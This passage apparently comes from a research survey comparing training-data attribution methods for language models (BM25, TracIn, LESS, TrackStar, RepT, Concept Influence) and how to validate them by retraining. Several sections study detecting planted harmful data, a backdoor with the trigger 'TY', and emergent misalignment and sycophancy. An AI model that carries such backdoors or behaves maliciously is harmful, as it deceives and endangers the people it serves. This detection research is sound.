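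If the aim is only to find text that supports a claim, a language model can do it better than BM25. The FASTTRACK method groups the training texts by topic, picks the groups whose keywords match the query, and asks GPT-4 whether each text supports the claim. It reached an F1 score of 0.72 on the Wikipedia facts. On VitaminC, a dataset in which some texts contradict others, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.55 for BM25. But like BM25, FASTTRACK does not use the model being explained, so the evidence it finds for a statement may not be where the model learned it.

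### Removing the shared words

BM25 ranked below TracIn and hidden states when queries and sources shared fewer words. Akyürek and colleagues also invented facts about numbered entities, each with four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and varied the wording of the relations between them. On these facts, TracIn's mean reciprocal rank was 1.00, compared with 0.996 for hidden states and 0.88 for BM25. Among the top ten results, 99.5% of TracIn's and 52% of BM25's were correct. The small candidate set again inflates the neural methods' scores, so this reversal is less certain than BM25's lead on real facts. Using invented facts is also not enough to produce the reversal, since BM25 did very well on Yu and colleagues' invented facts, whose documents share distinctive words with the queries.

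The swapped facts in the table come from a test that Jiao and colleagues designed to reduce BM25's advantage. They picked 20 answers, such as "Microsoft", and replaced each with a wrong one in half of its training examples. The queries were new prompts to which the model consistently gave the wrong answer. For instance, after training on an example in which caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada, the model answered that Pietro Ferrero, an Italian, had died in Canada. Gradient cosine did better than BM25 on every model. It also did better than hidden states on both small models and tied with them at 0.63 on Llama 3.1 8B.

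This comparison may favour gradients, although Jiao and colleagues call it fairer. Every altered example with the expected wrong answer counts as correct, so TracIn benefits from its tendency to match the answer word, which produced the irrelevant list of states. Still, the altered examples clearly had an effect as a group, raising the share of swapped answers on the 8B model from 2% to 44%.

Jiao and colleagues also removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each query or entity and retrained the models. On the real facts, LESS's top 50 contained only 4% of the labelled examples for the 8B model, while BM25's contained 87%. Yet the model got 29% of the facts right after retraining without LESS's top ten, compared with 39% without BM25's. On the swapped facts, the wrong answers fell to 1% when the removed examples were ranked by gradient cosine, 20% by hidden states and 27% by BM25. The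 study did not test random removal, so the differences between methods are more informative than the size of any one drop.

### Finding harmful training data

Hidden states often do best at finding a kind of example rather than a particular fact. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on data with known categories. The table shows how often the top-ranked example for Llama 2 belonged to the expected category. DataInf, which Vitel and Chhabra also used, is a fast approximation of the influence function.

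| Task | Random guess | Gradient dot product | DataInf | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 8% of the data | 8% | 0.1% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | about 20% | 26.7% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten grammatical changes | about 10% | 14.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | about 10% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

For a request about insider trading, DataInf's top result was advice on recycling paper, while the top result from hidden states was instructions for identity theft. But only 51% of the top 20 results from hidden states for Llama 2, and 16% for Mistral, were among the 20 harmful examples.

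Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence functions performed poorly. The inverse Hessian is only approximate, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in the parameters need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour. They regard the last as the most fundamental.

Gradient size seems to explain much of the failure too. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, again looked for harmful examples with Llama 2. Only 3.5% of plain TracIn's top ten were harmful, but normalising the gradients raised this to 63.5%, and LESS, which uses cosine similarity and Adam's rescaling, reached 90.4%. The first study's results are therefore much stronger evidence against unnormalised scores than against gradients in general.

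Jiao and colleagues made the task harder by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 for a random one. For Llama 3.1 8B, hidden states averaged 0.99 and LESS 0.63. When the ordinary data also included refusals of harmful requests, hidden states fell to 0.59 and LESS to 0.37, because neither method reliably separated harmful answers from refusals on the same subject. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.83 without the refusals and 0.82 with them.

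One of their side experiments is directly relevant to the full gradient's failure with AMD OLMo's own answers. The queries above paired a harmful prompt with a reference answer. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia's own unsafe answers instead, the score for gradient cosine fell from 1.00 to 0.003 on one dataset and from 0.65 to 0.006 on another, which is no better than chance. Four other gradient methods, including EK-FAC, had similar drops. The unsafe examples did make the model less safe overall, so it is harder to argue here that the expected examples were irrelevant. Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy gradients, which fits the argument that the loss gradients of a model's own samples average to zero. They do not report how hidden states did on these queries.

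Methods that found the unsafe examples also did not necessarily find the ones that mattered most. Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained the 8B model. On prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of fully harmful answers fell from 60% to 55% when they removed LESS's choices but rose to 74% when they removed those chosen using hidden states. Each dataset had only 10 to 30 test prompts, so individual figures are noisy, but LESS also did better than hidden states on the other two datasets.

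Gradients had no advantage for choosing fine-tuning data. On three benchmarks, models trained on the selected data averaged 60.6% with gradient cosine similarity, 61.8% with random selection and 63.0% with a weighted average of hidden states. Scoring the data took about nine hours with gradients and four with hidden states.

### Gradients of hidden states

RepT, the method that Li and colleagues propose in the follow-up, combines hidden states with gradients. Instead of asking how the weights should change, it asks how a hidden state $H$ should change to make the answer more probable. Each example gets a signature with two halves:

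$$h(z)=\big[\,H_{\text{last prompt token}},\ \nabla_{H}L_{\text{first answer token}}\,\big].$$

The first half of a RepT signature describes the prompt as the model has processed it, and the second half describes the change needed at the start of the answer. The score is the cosine between two signatures. RepT uses the layer that differs most from the one before it, or the last layer if none stands out.

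Li and colleagues tested three kinds of planted data. The first was 250 harmful examples among 5,000. The second was a backdoor, in which 5% of the prompts began with the trigger "TY" and had answers with altered sentiment. The third was 100 false answers among 1,000 examples, such as giving the symbol for silver as "Na". The table gives the share of planted examples among the top 100 for Llama 2 7B.

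| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | False symbol for silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Influence function | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| TracIn, normalised | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| LESS | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

RepT was also nearly perfect on the two other models. The planted data caused the behaviour, since the models almost never showed it after training on clean data. However, the main comparison leaves out plain hidden states and BM25. BM25 might have done well on two of these tasks, because a search for the rare word "TY" would find the backdoor data, and the false answers all contain "Na". In a separate test on harmful data, the two halves of the signature worked better together than either alone.

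In the last layer, the gradient at the first answer token depends only on the prediction made at that position, so a false statement at the end of a long answer would not affect it. RepT can score an example's individual tokens, but only after the signature has ranked that example near the top. The cosine also gives more weight to whichever half of the signature has the larger norm, just as the full gradient's cosine gives more weight to components with large gradients.

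RepT saves the most time when fine-tuning changes all the weights. For Llama 2 7B, LESS took 140 hours and RepT took 26 minutes. In the same comparison, harmful examples made up 85% of LESS's top 100 after LoRA fine-tuning but only 28% after full fine-tuning. This is consistent with the idea that gradients over all parameters can hide a useful signal, although the two kinds of fine-tuning also produce different models.

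### Influence on a concept

Someone who asks why a model gives malicious advice usually cares about the malice more than the exact words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore change the query. They start with a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states that corresponds to a trait, such as one along which hidden states move when answers become more malicious. The strength of the trait in a text $x$ is $f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of this strength:

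$$\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $H$ is again the Hessian and the sign is left out. The result estimates how much training on $z$ changed the trait's strength in $x$.

They also derive two approximations that need no gradients. Projection difference measures how much further the training answer lies along $v$ than the model's own answer to the same prompt. The vector filter measures only how far the training answer lies along $v$. Suppose one training answer lies at 5 and the model's own answer at 4, while for a second example the values are 3 and 0. The filter ranks the first example higher (5 against 3), but projection difference ranks the second higher (3 against 1), which makes more sense because the model would have behaved much like the first example anyway. The derivation replaces two large matrices with the identity matrix and does not bound the resulting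 error, so the support for both approximations comes from experiments.

Kowal and colleagues tested all of these methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. Removing the examples that Concept Influence scored highest reduced malicious answers the most on all four datasets. Training on only the top-scoring 10–20% of examples could make the model more malicious than training on all of them. With insecure code, the maliciousness score from an automated judge rose from about 1 out of 100 to roughly 10.

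| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 s |
| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Influence function | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |

The last two times exclude the time spent estimating the Hessian. The faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on wrong solutions to maths problems, which contain nothing openly malicious. For sycophancy, projection difference beat Concept Influence on two of the four datasets.

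On real conversations, the simplest method, the vector filter, did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all of the OpenAssistant data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8.

Because it involved retraining, this result is stronger evidence of influence than the retrieval tests. Concept Influence may also be less affected by the noise in a model's own answers, which served as the queries here, because the gradient of $f_v$ has no general reason to average to zero over sampled answers. Kowal and colleagues did not test this. The method's main limitation is that someone must first choose a concept and find a direction for it. It can identify the data that made a model malicious, but not the document from which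 the model learned a particular date.

### Can a cheap method stand in for gradients?

If two methods ranked training examples in nearly the same order, researchers could use whichever needed less compute. Schoenegger and Roth checked how closely the rankings from 12 methods agreed on the seven models and five datasets described earlier. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate text-embedding models and three used shared words.

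Methods of the same family agreed moderately at best on how to rank the 1,000 documents, and methods of different families hardly agreed at all. The pattern was similar for every model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family, and between families it passed 65% only for shared words and text embeddings. Since this test is lenient, as noted earlier, the low figures are good evidence that gradients and the methods that need less compute measure different things.

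Reading some of the closest matches suggested why. Word-based methods often matched the instructions that many prompts shared, while gradients, hidden states and text embeddings sometimes grouped examples by behaviour, for instance a refusal with a statement of the model's knowledge cut-off date. The BM25 result needs some caution because Schoenegger and Roth used BM25 in an unusual way, representing each document by its list of BM25 scores against all the training documents and comparing these lists.

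A method that needs less compute therefore cannot show what a gradient method would have found, but it may still do the same job. Hidden states are a sensible first choice for finding harmful examples, and BM25 for finding a document that states a fact. Success at either task is weak evidence of influence, because Jiao and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both found in retraining experiments that gradients could pick more influential examples while retrieving far fewer of the labelled ones.

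When researchers shortlist candidates with BM25 to save compute, gradient scoring cannot find influential examples that the shortlist missed. The retraining results suggest there may be many such examples. Schoenegger and Roth recommend shortlisting with a method from the same family instead, such as a gradient score that takes less compute.

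## Whether a retrieved example really influenced the output

Someone who asks which training example an output came from may want an example that states the same thing, or one whose removal from the training data would change the output. Reading an example is enough to check the first, but checking the second takes an experiment on the model.

Suppose that 50 documents state a fact, and that after training on $n$ of them a model gives the correct answer with probability $1-0.9^n$. With all 50, the probability is 0.9948. Removing any one document lowers it by only about 0.0006, but removing all 50 lowers it to zero. A text search that returned these documents as sources for the fact would be correct, even though each one has almost no effect on its own.

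An example can also influence the output without stating the fact. Park and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a sentence about Bulgarians. It could also infer which country has the largest pyramid from one sentence that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt.

### Removing examples and retraining

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out that leave-one-out retraining works for any kind of model. But it requires a training run for each example, and the results are noisy. Two runs on the same data give different models if the starting parameters or the order of the examples differ. If the answer's probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, an effect of 0.0006 would reach two standard errors only after about 9,000 runs with the document and as many without it.

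Removing a method's top-ranked examples together produces a larger effect and takes one new run per query and method. It doesn't show which of the removed examples mattered, and it needs a comparison with random removal, because losing any data can make a model worse. A method could also find half of the sources and still seem to have failed, since removing 25 of the 50 documents in the example above leaves the probability at 0.93.

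In 2023, Park and colleagues used group removal to check FTRACE-TREX, a retrieval benchmark from Akyürek and colleagues. They chose 50 facts that mT5-small had learned, removed training examples in three ways, and averaged the results over eight models.

| How the examples were chosen | Mean reciprocal rank | Accuracy lost after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.42 | 34% |
| BM25 | 0.77 | 10% |
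| Labels for the facts each example states | not applicable | 12% |

Removing the examples TRAK chose hurt the model nearly three times as much as removing the labelled examples, although TRAK was much worse than BM25 at finding labelled examples. Removing the labelled examples should have hurt most, since it leaves no direct statement of the facts in the training data. Park and colleagues conclude that finding text that supports a statement is a different task from finding the data that caused the model to make it. They doubt that labelling errors alone could explain such a large gap.

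The size of TRAK's lead is less certain. In the later retraining test by Yu and colleagues, removing the examples selected by the published TRAK score lowered accuracy by only 8 points. As in that test, some of the damage may come from removing examples that teach a general pattern.

### Predicting the results of training on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score tests all of a method's scores, not only the highest. Researchers train models on random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the data and record each model's output $f(q;S_j)$ on the query. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores $\tau(z,q)$ for the examples in it. The result is the rank correlation between the two lists:

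$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(q;S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z,q)\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

Suppose examples A, B and C score 3, 1 and −1. The predictions for the subsets AB, AC and BC are 4, 2 and 0. If the retrained models assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 to the answer, the method ranks AB first correctly but swaps the other two, and the correlation is 0.5.

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough. The same models can be reused for every query and method, but this is still far too many for a large language model. *LoRIF* therefore replaced the score with a single extra training step for its larger models.

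Noise lowers this score even for a perfect method. If random variation between training runs changes the output as much as the choice of subset does, the highest expected correlation is about 0.71. Training several models on each subset and averaging their outputs raises this limit, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of models.

The score also assumes that the effects of individual documents add up, which they may not. In the 50-document example, the individual effects sum to 0.03, but removing the whole group lowers the probability by 0.99.

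With enough retrained models, one can estimate each example's effect by fitting a linear model that predicts a retrained model's output from which examples were in its training subset. Park and colleagues compared the scores from several attribution methods with estimates of this kind for a small image classifier. TRAK's scores, averaged over 100 trained models, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the estimates, and TracIn's had a correlation of 0.00.

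### One more training step on an 8-billion-parameter model

Developers can often afford a model's original training only once, which rules out retraining as a test. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the single extra training step, in a form called the tail-patch test. The test trains the finished model on one retrieved passage at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability over the top ten passages a method retrieves.

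They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes over English C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens. The queries were 5,415 facts in a fixed form, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". For each fact, their gradient method, TrackStar, searched the whole collection without first using BM25 to shortlist passages.

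TrackStar uses the gradients of all parameters except the token embedding, and corrects them before comparing them:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

$V$ is a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, which the optimizer, Adafactor, already keeps during training. Dividing the gradient by $\sqrt{V}$ shrinks the components that are large for nearly every example. If two parameters typically have gradients of 10 and 0.1, a gradient of (10, 0.1) becomes (1, 1). This addresses the imbalance behind component dilution without discarding any component.

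$P$ is a random projection, two-sided like LoGra's, that reduces each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers. $R$ is the curvature estimated from the projected gradients. Since both gradients are multiplied by $R^{-1/2}$, the score contains the inverse curvature, as in an influence function.

Chang and colleagues found that the passages retrieved with an ordinary $R$ often resembled the prompt template only in wording. They therefore estimated $R$ mostly from the gradients of the queries, so that it suppresses about 1,000 directions that the queries share.

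The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and on a set of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. C4 has no such labels, so another language model judged whether a passage supported the fact. Gecko is a text-embedding model. The tail-patch columns give the average rise in the answer's probability, in percentage points.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | Mean reciprocal rank, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
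|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| Gradient cosine, optimizer correction only | 0.300 | 0.71 | 0.252 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | not applicable | 0.52 | not available | not available |

BM25 is far better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but a training step on TrackStar's passages raises the answer's probability more than twice as much as a step on BM25's. Training on the labelled sentences also has less effect than training on TrackStar's passages. TrackStar still put a supporting passage in its top ten out of 365 million for 51.5% of the facts, and it agreed more with the text-based judgement as the models grew and trained for longer.

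Many of the other passages have a plausible connection to the answer. Given a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a professor named Alemayehu Mariam, and the model may have guessed the place from the name. Other results seem to be noise. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about the film *Happy Gilmore*.

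The tail-patch test has almost no training noise because it always starts from the same model. But it measures the effect of training on a passage now, which may be small even if the model originally learned a fact from that passage. The Wikipedia sentences were not the model's training set, so those results only show the effects of hypothetical training.

The test also suits gradient methods, because TracIn's derivation approximates the effect of this kind of step. And it favors passages that merely repeat the answer. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is an English word, one highly ranked passage repeated a notice that an entry was "only available in English". A step on that passage could raise the probability of "English" for many questions about language.

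Without any correction, the dot product raised the answer's probability by only 0.35 points on Wikipedia, compared with 0.65 for plain cosine similarity, even though it should in theory do best because it estimates the change in loss directly. Chang and colleagues think normalisation removes noise. Another possible reason is that Adafactor usually caps the size of an update, so a passage with a very long gradient doesn't produce a proportionally long step.

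These experiments also show how much a retrieval score depends on the number of candidates. With about 300 incorrect candidates per fact, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. In the full search of 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001.

### Further training as the standard for a finished model

The tail-patch test trains the model on one passage alone. Wei and colleagues propose a further-training standard for finished models, which instead measures how sensitive the model is to an example when the rest of the training data is present.

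To measure this, Wei and colleagues continue training the finished model twice, once on the full dataset $D$ and once without example $z$. The influence of $z$ on the query $q$ is the average difference in loss:

$$a(z,q)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(q;\theta_{D\setminus z})-L(q;\theta_D)\big].$$

The average is over random orders of the training data. The comparison with a run on the full dataset is needed because training rarely ends at an exact minimum, so the loss would change even if nothing were removed.

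For text, they used a BERT model that classifies film reviews. Measuring the influence of just 50 training examples, with 100 random orders for each, took 5,000 runs. To reduce noise, they subtracted a small multiple of the example's loss from every batch, instead of dropping the example from the one batch that contained it. This made the result depend less on where in the run the example would have appeared. Agreement with gradient scores rose as they averaged over more runs, with most of the gain in the first 10 or 20.

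As further training went on, influence functions matched its effects more steadily than first-order scores did, but never as closely as first-order scores did at their best. For BERT and an image classifier, every gradient method matched those effects poorly. These results are weak on the test that Wei and colleagues consider fairest to gradient methods.

Dot products generally did better than cosine similarity, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found. The difference may come from what each study measured. Wei and colleagues compared scores across a random sample of examples, where gradient size helps predict the size of the effect. Chang and colleagues looked only at the top ten of millions of passages, and a few passages with extreme gradients can fill those places.

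### Retraining checks in DABGO and STRIDE

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* introduces DABGO, a method that trains one copy of the model towards a generated text for ten steps and another copy away from it. The training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies rank highest.

To check the ranking, the researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. They removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages for a generated text and retrained from scratch. Removing the passages DABGO ranked highest raised the loss on that text more than removing those ranked highest by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko.

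This directly tests influence on text that a model wrote itself, but it covers only four generated texts. The researchers also cut the books into overlapping passages of 256 tokens, with a new one starting every 128 tokens, so most of the text appears in two passages. Deleting a single passage leaves all of its words in the data, because its two neighbours contain them. A method that returns runs of neighbouring passages would therefore cause a larger drop than one that returns single passages from different places, even if both had found equally important text.

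DABGO's version of the tail-patch test is harder to interpret because it measures the relative change in the text's probability but ignores the direction, so passages that make the text less probable count as successes. On Wikipedia text, a training step on the top ten passages changed the probability by 77.7% for DABGO, 57.0% for BM25 and 8.9% for TrackStar. Random passages changed it by 8.8%, so TrackStar did no better than chance. TrackStar's strong result in the larger study evidently doesn't carry over to every model and kind of query. The DABGO experiments also left out the correction based on the queries.

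*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) avoids weight gradients. It divides the training data into 1,000 overlapping subsets and, for each one, learns a small adjustment to the model's hidden states that imitates the effect of training on that subset. It then identifies which individual examples best explain the adjustments' effects on a query, assuming that only a few examples matter.

Dagli and colleagues report linear datamodeling scores based on 256 subsets, for models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.18, and LoGra between 0.11 and 0.13. GTE, a text-embedding model, scored between 0.10 and 0.13 without using the trained model, and beat LoGra on the largest model. None of these methods predicts the effects of retraining well. LoGra was also at a disadvantage because Dagli and colleagues reduced each weight matrix's gradient to about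 64 numbers, and larger projections had greatly improved LoGra's score on GPT-2 small.

Such a test takes a lot of compute. By a standard estimate, training 256 copies of the largest model on 30% of its 18.2 billion tokens would take one H100 most of a year. Dagli and colleagues list a single H100 for their experiments, so the reference models may have had much less training than this.

The STRIDE paper tested the effect of removing training examples only on small image and tabular models, where taking out STRIDE's top examples lowered the predicted probability far more than random removal did. For language models, it used a tail-patch test to compare STRIDE's choices with random examples. The differences were close to zero and varied in sign. The paper counts negative values as a success, but by its own formula a negative value means STRIDE's choices raised the text's probability less than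 random examples did.

Another of their experiments separates resemblance from influence more clearly. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on web text that included 100 copies each of some problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The model then solved 82% to 90% of the leaked problems but only 10% to 12% of the others, which shows that it had learned from the copies. AirRep, a text encoder trained for attribution, found the leaked copy for 90% of the problems the model had memorised and 94% of those it had not, so it recognised matching text whether or not that text had affected the model.

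LoGra's scores depend on the model, but they were erratic. In one model with 45 leaked problems, LoGra ranked the leaked copy near the top for 15 problems and near the bottom, with a large negative score, for 12. A negative score would mean that training on a copy of the problem made the model worse at solving it.

### What this means for the case against full gradients

Hinterleitner and colleagues base their case against the full gradient on how well it retrieves the expected example, but that example may not have influenced the model's answer. TRAK and TrackStar were both much worse than BM25 at finding the expected text but much better at finding text that changed the model, so a method can score low on retrieval and still find influential examples.

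The retrieval tests are easier to defend as comparisons between gradient methods, because among these methods retrieval and influence tend to agree. Chang and colleagues tested six versions of their score on the Wikipedia sentences, from the plain dot product to the full TrackStar. Across the six, the rank correlation between mean reciprocal rank and the tail-patch result was about 0.83. If this also held for selected components, the subset that retrieved more originals would probably find more influential examples too. But all six versions used nearly all the parameters, and the answers were known facts, not text sampled from the model.

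A few studies have retrained models to compare parts of the gradient, but for other purposes. Yeh and colleagues came closest, since they removed the proponents of single predictions, but they used a tiny news classifier. Vitel and Chhabra cleaned up training sets, and Gu and colleagues selected fine-tuning data. Gu and colleagues note that the compute needed for leave-one-out retraining pushes researchers towards tests of this kind. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) trained GPT-2 on only the highest-ranked examples, but to test gradient compression by dropout, not to compare parts of the gradient.

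Li and colleagues also used the linear datamodeling score to test components separately in an image generator. They split its LoRA parameters into 128 groups, which differed greatly in how well they predicted the real effects of training on different subsets of the data. The attention output projections did better than the query, key and value projections of the layers that read the text prompt. In a retrieval test, the best groups for tracing an image's style were not the best for tracing its background, so the best choice of components may depend on which aspect of an output one wants to explain.

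No study seems to have retrained a language model to test whether full gradients or selected components better explain its answers. The Vienna setup would make this fairly easy. At the training speed AMD reports, one processor could train on all 988 examples, which contain at most about 2 million tokens, in under three minutes. Fine-tuning the base model on 500 random halves of the data, with three passes each, would take one processor about 35 hours, far less than the Vienna study spent on random projection.

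With these 500 models, researchers could compute a linear datamodeling score for the full gradient, every component and BM25 on the same answers. They could choose the components using half of the queries and test them on the rest. This would show whether the components that retrieve more originals also better predict the effect of the training data. The result would not settle what influenced the released AMD OLMo, because the answers would have to come from a model fine-tuned on these examples alone.
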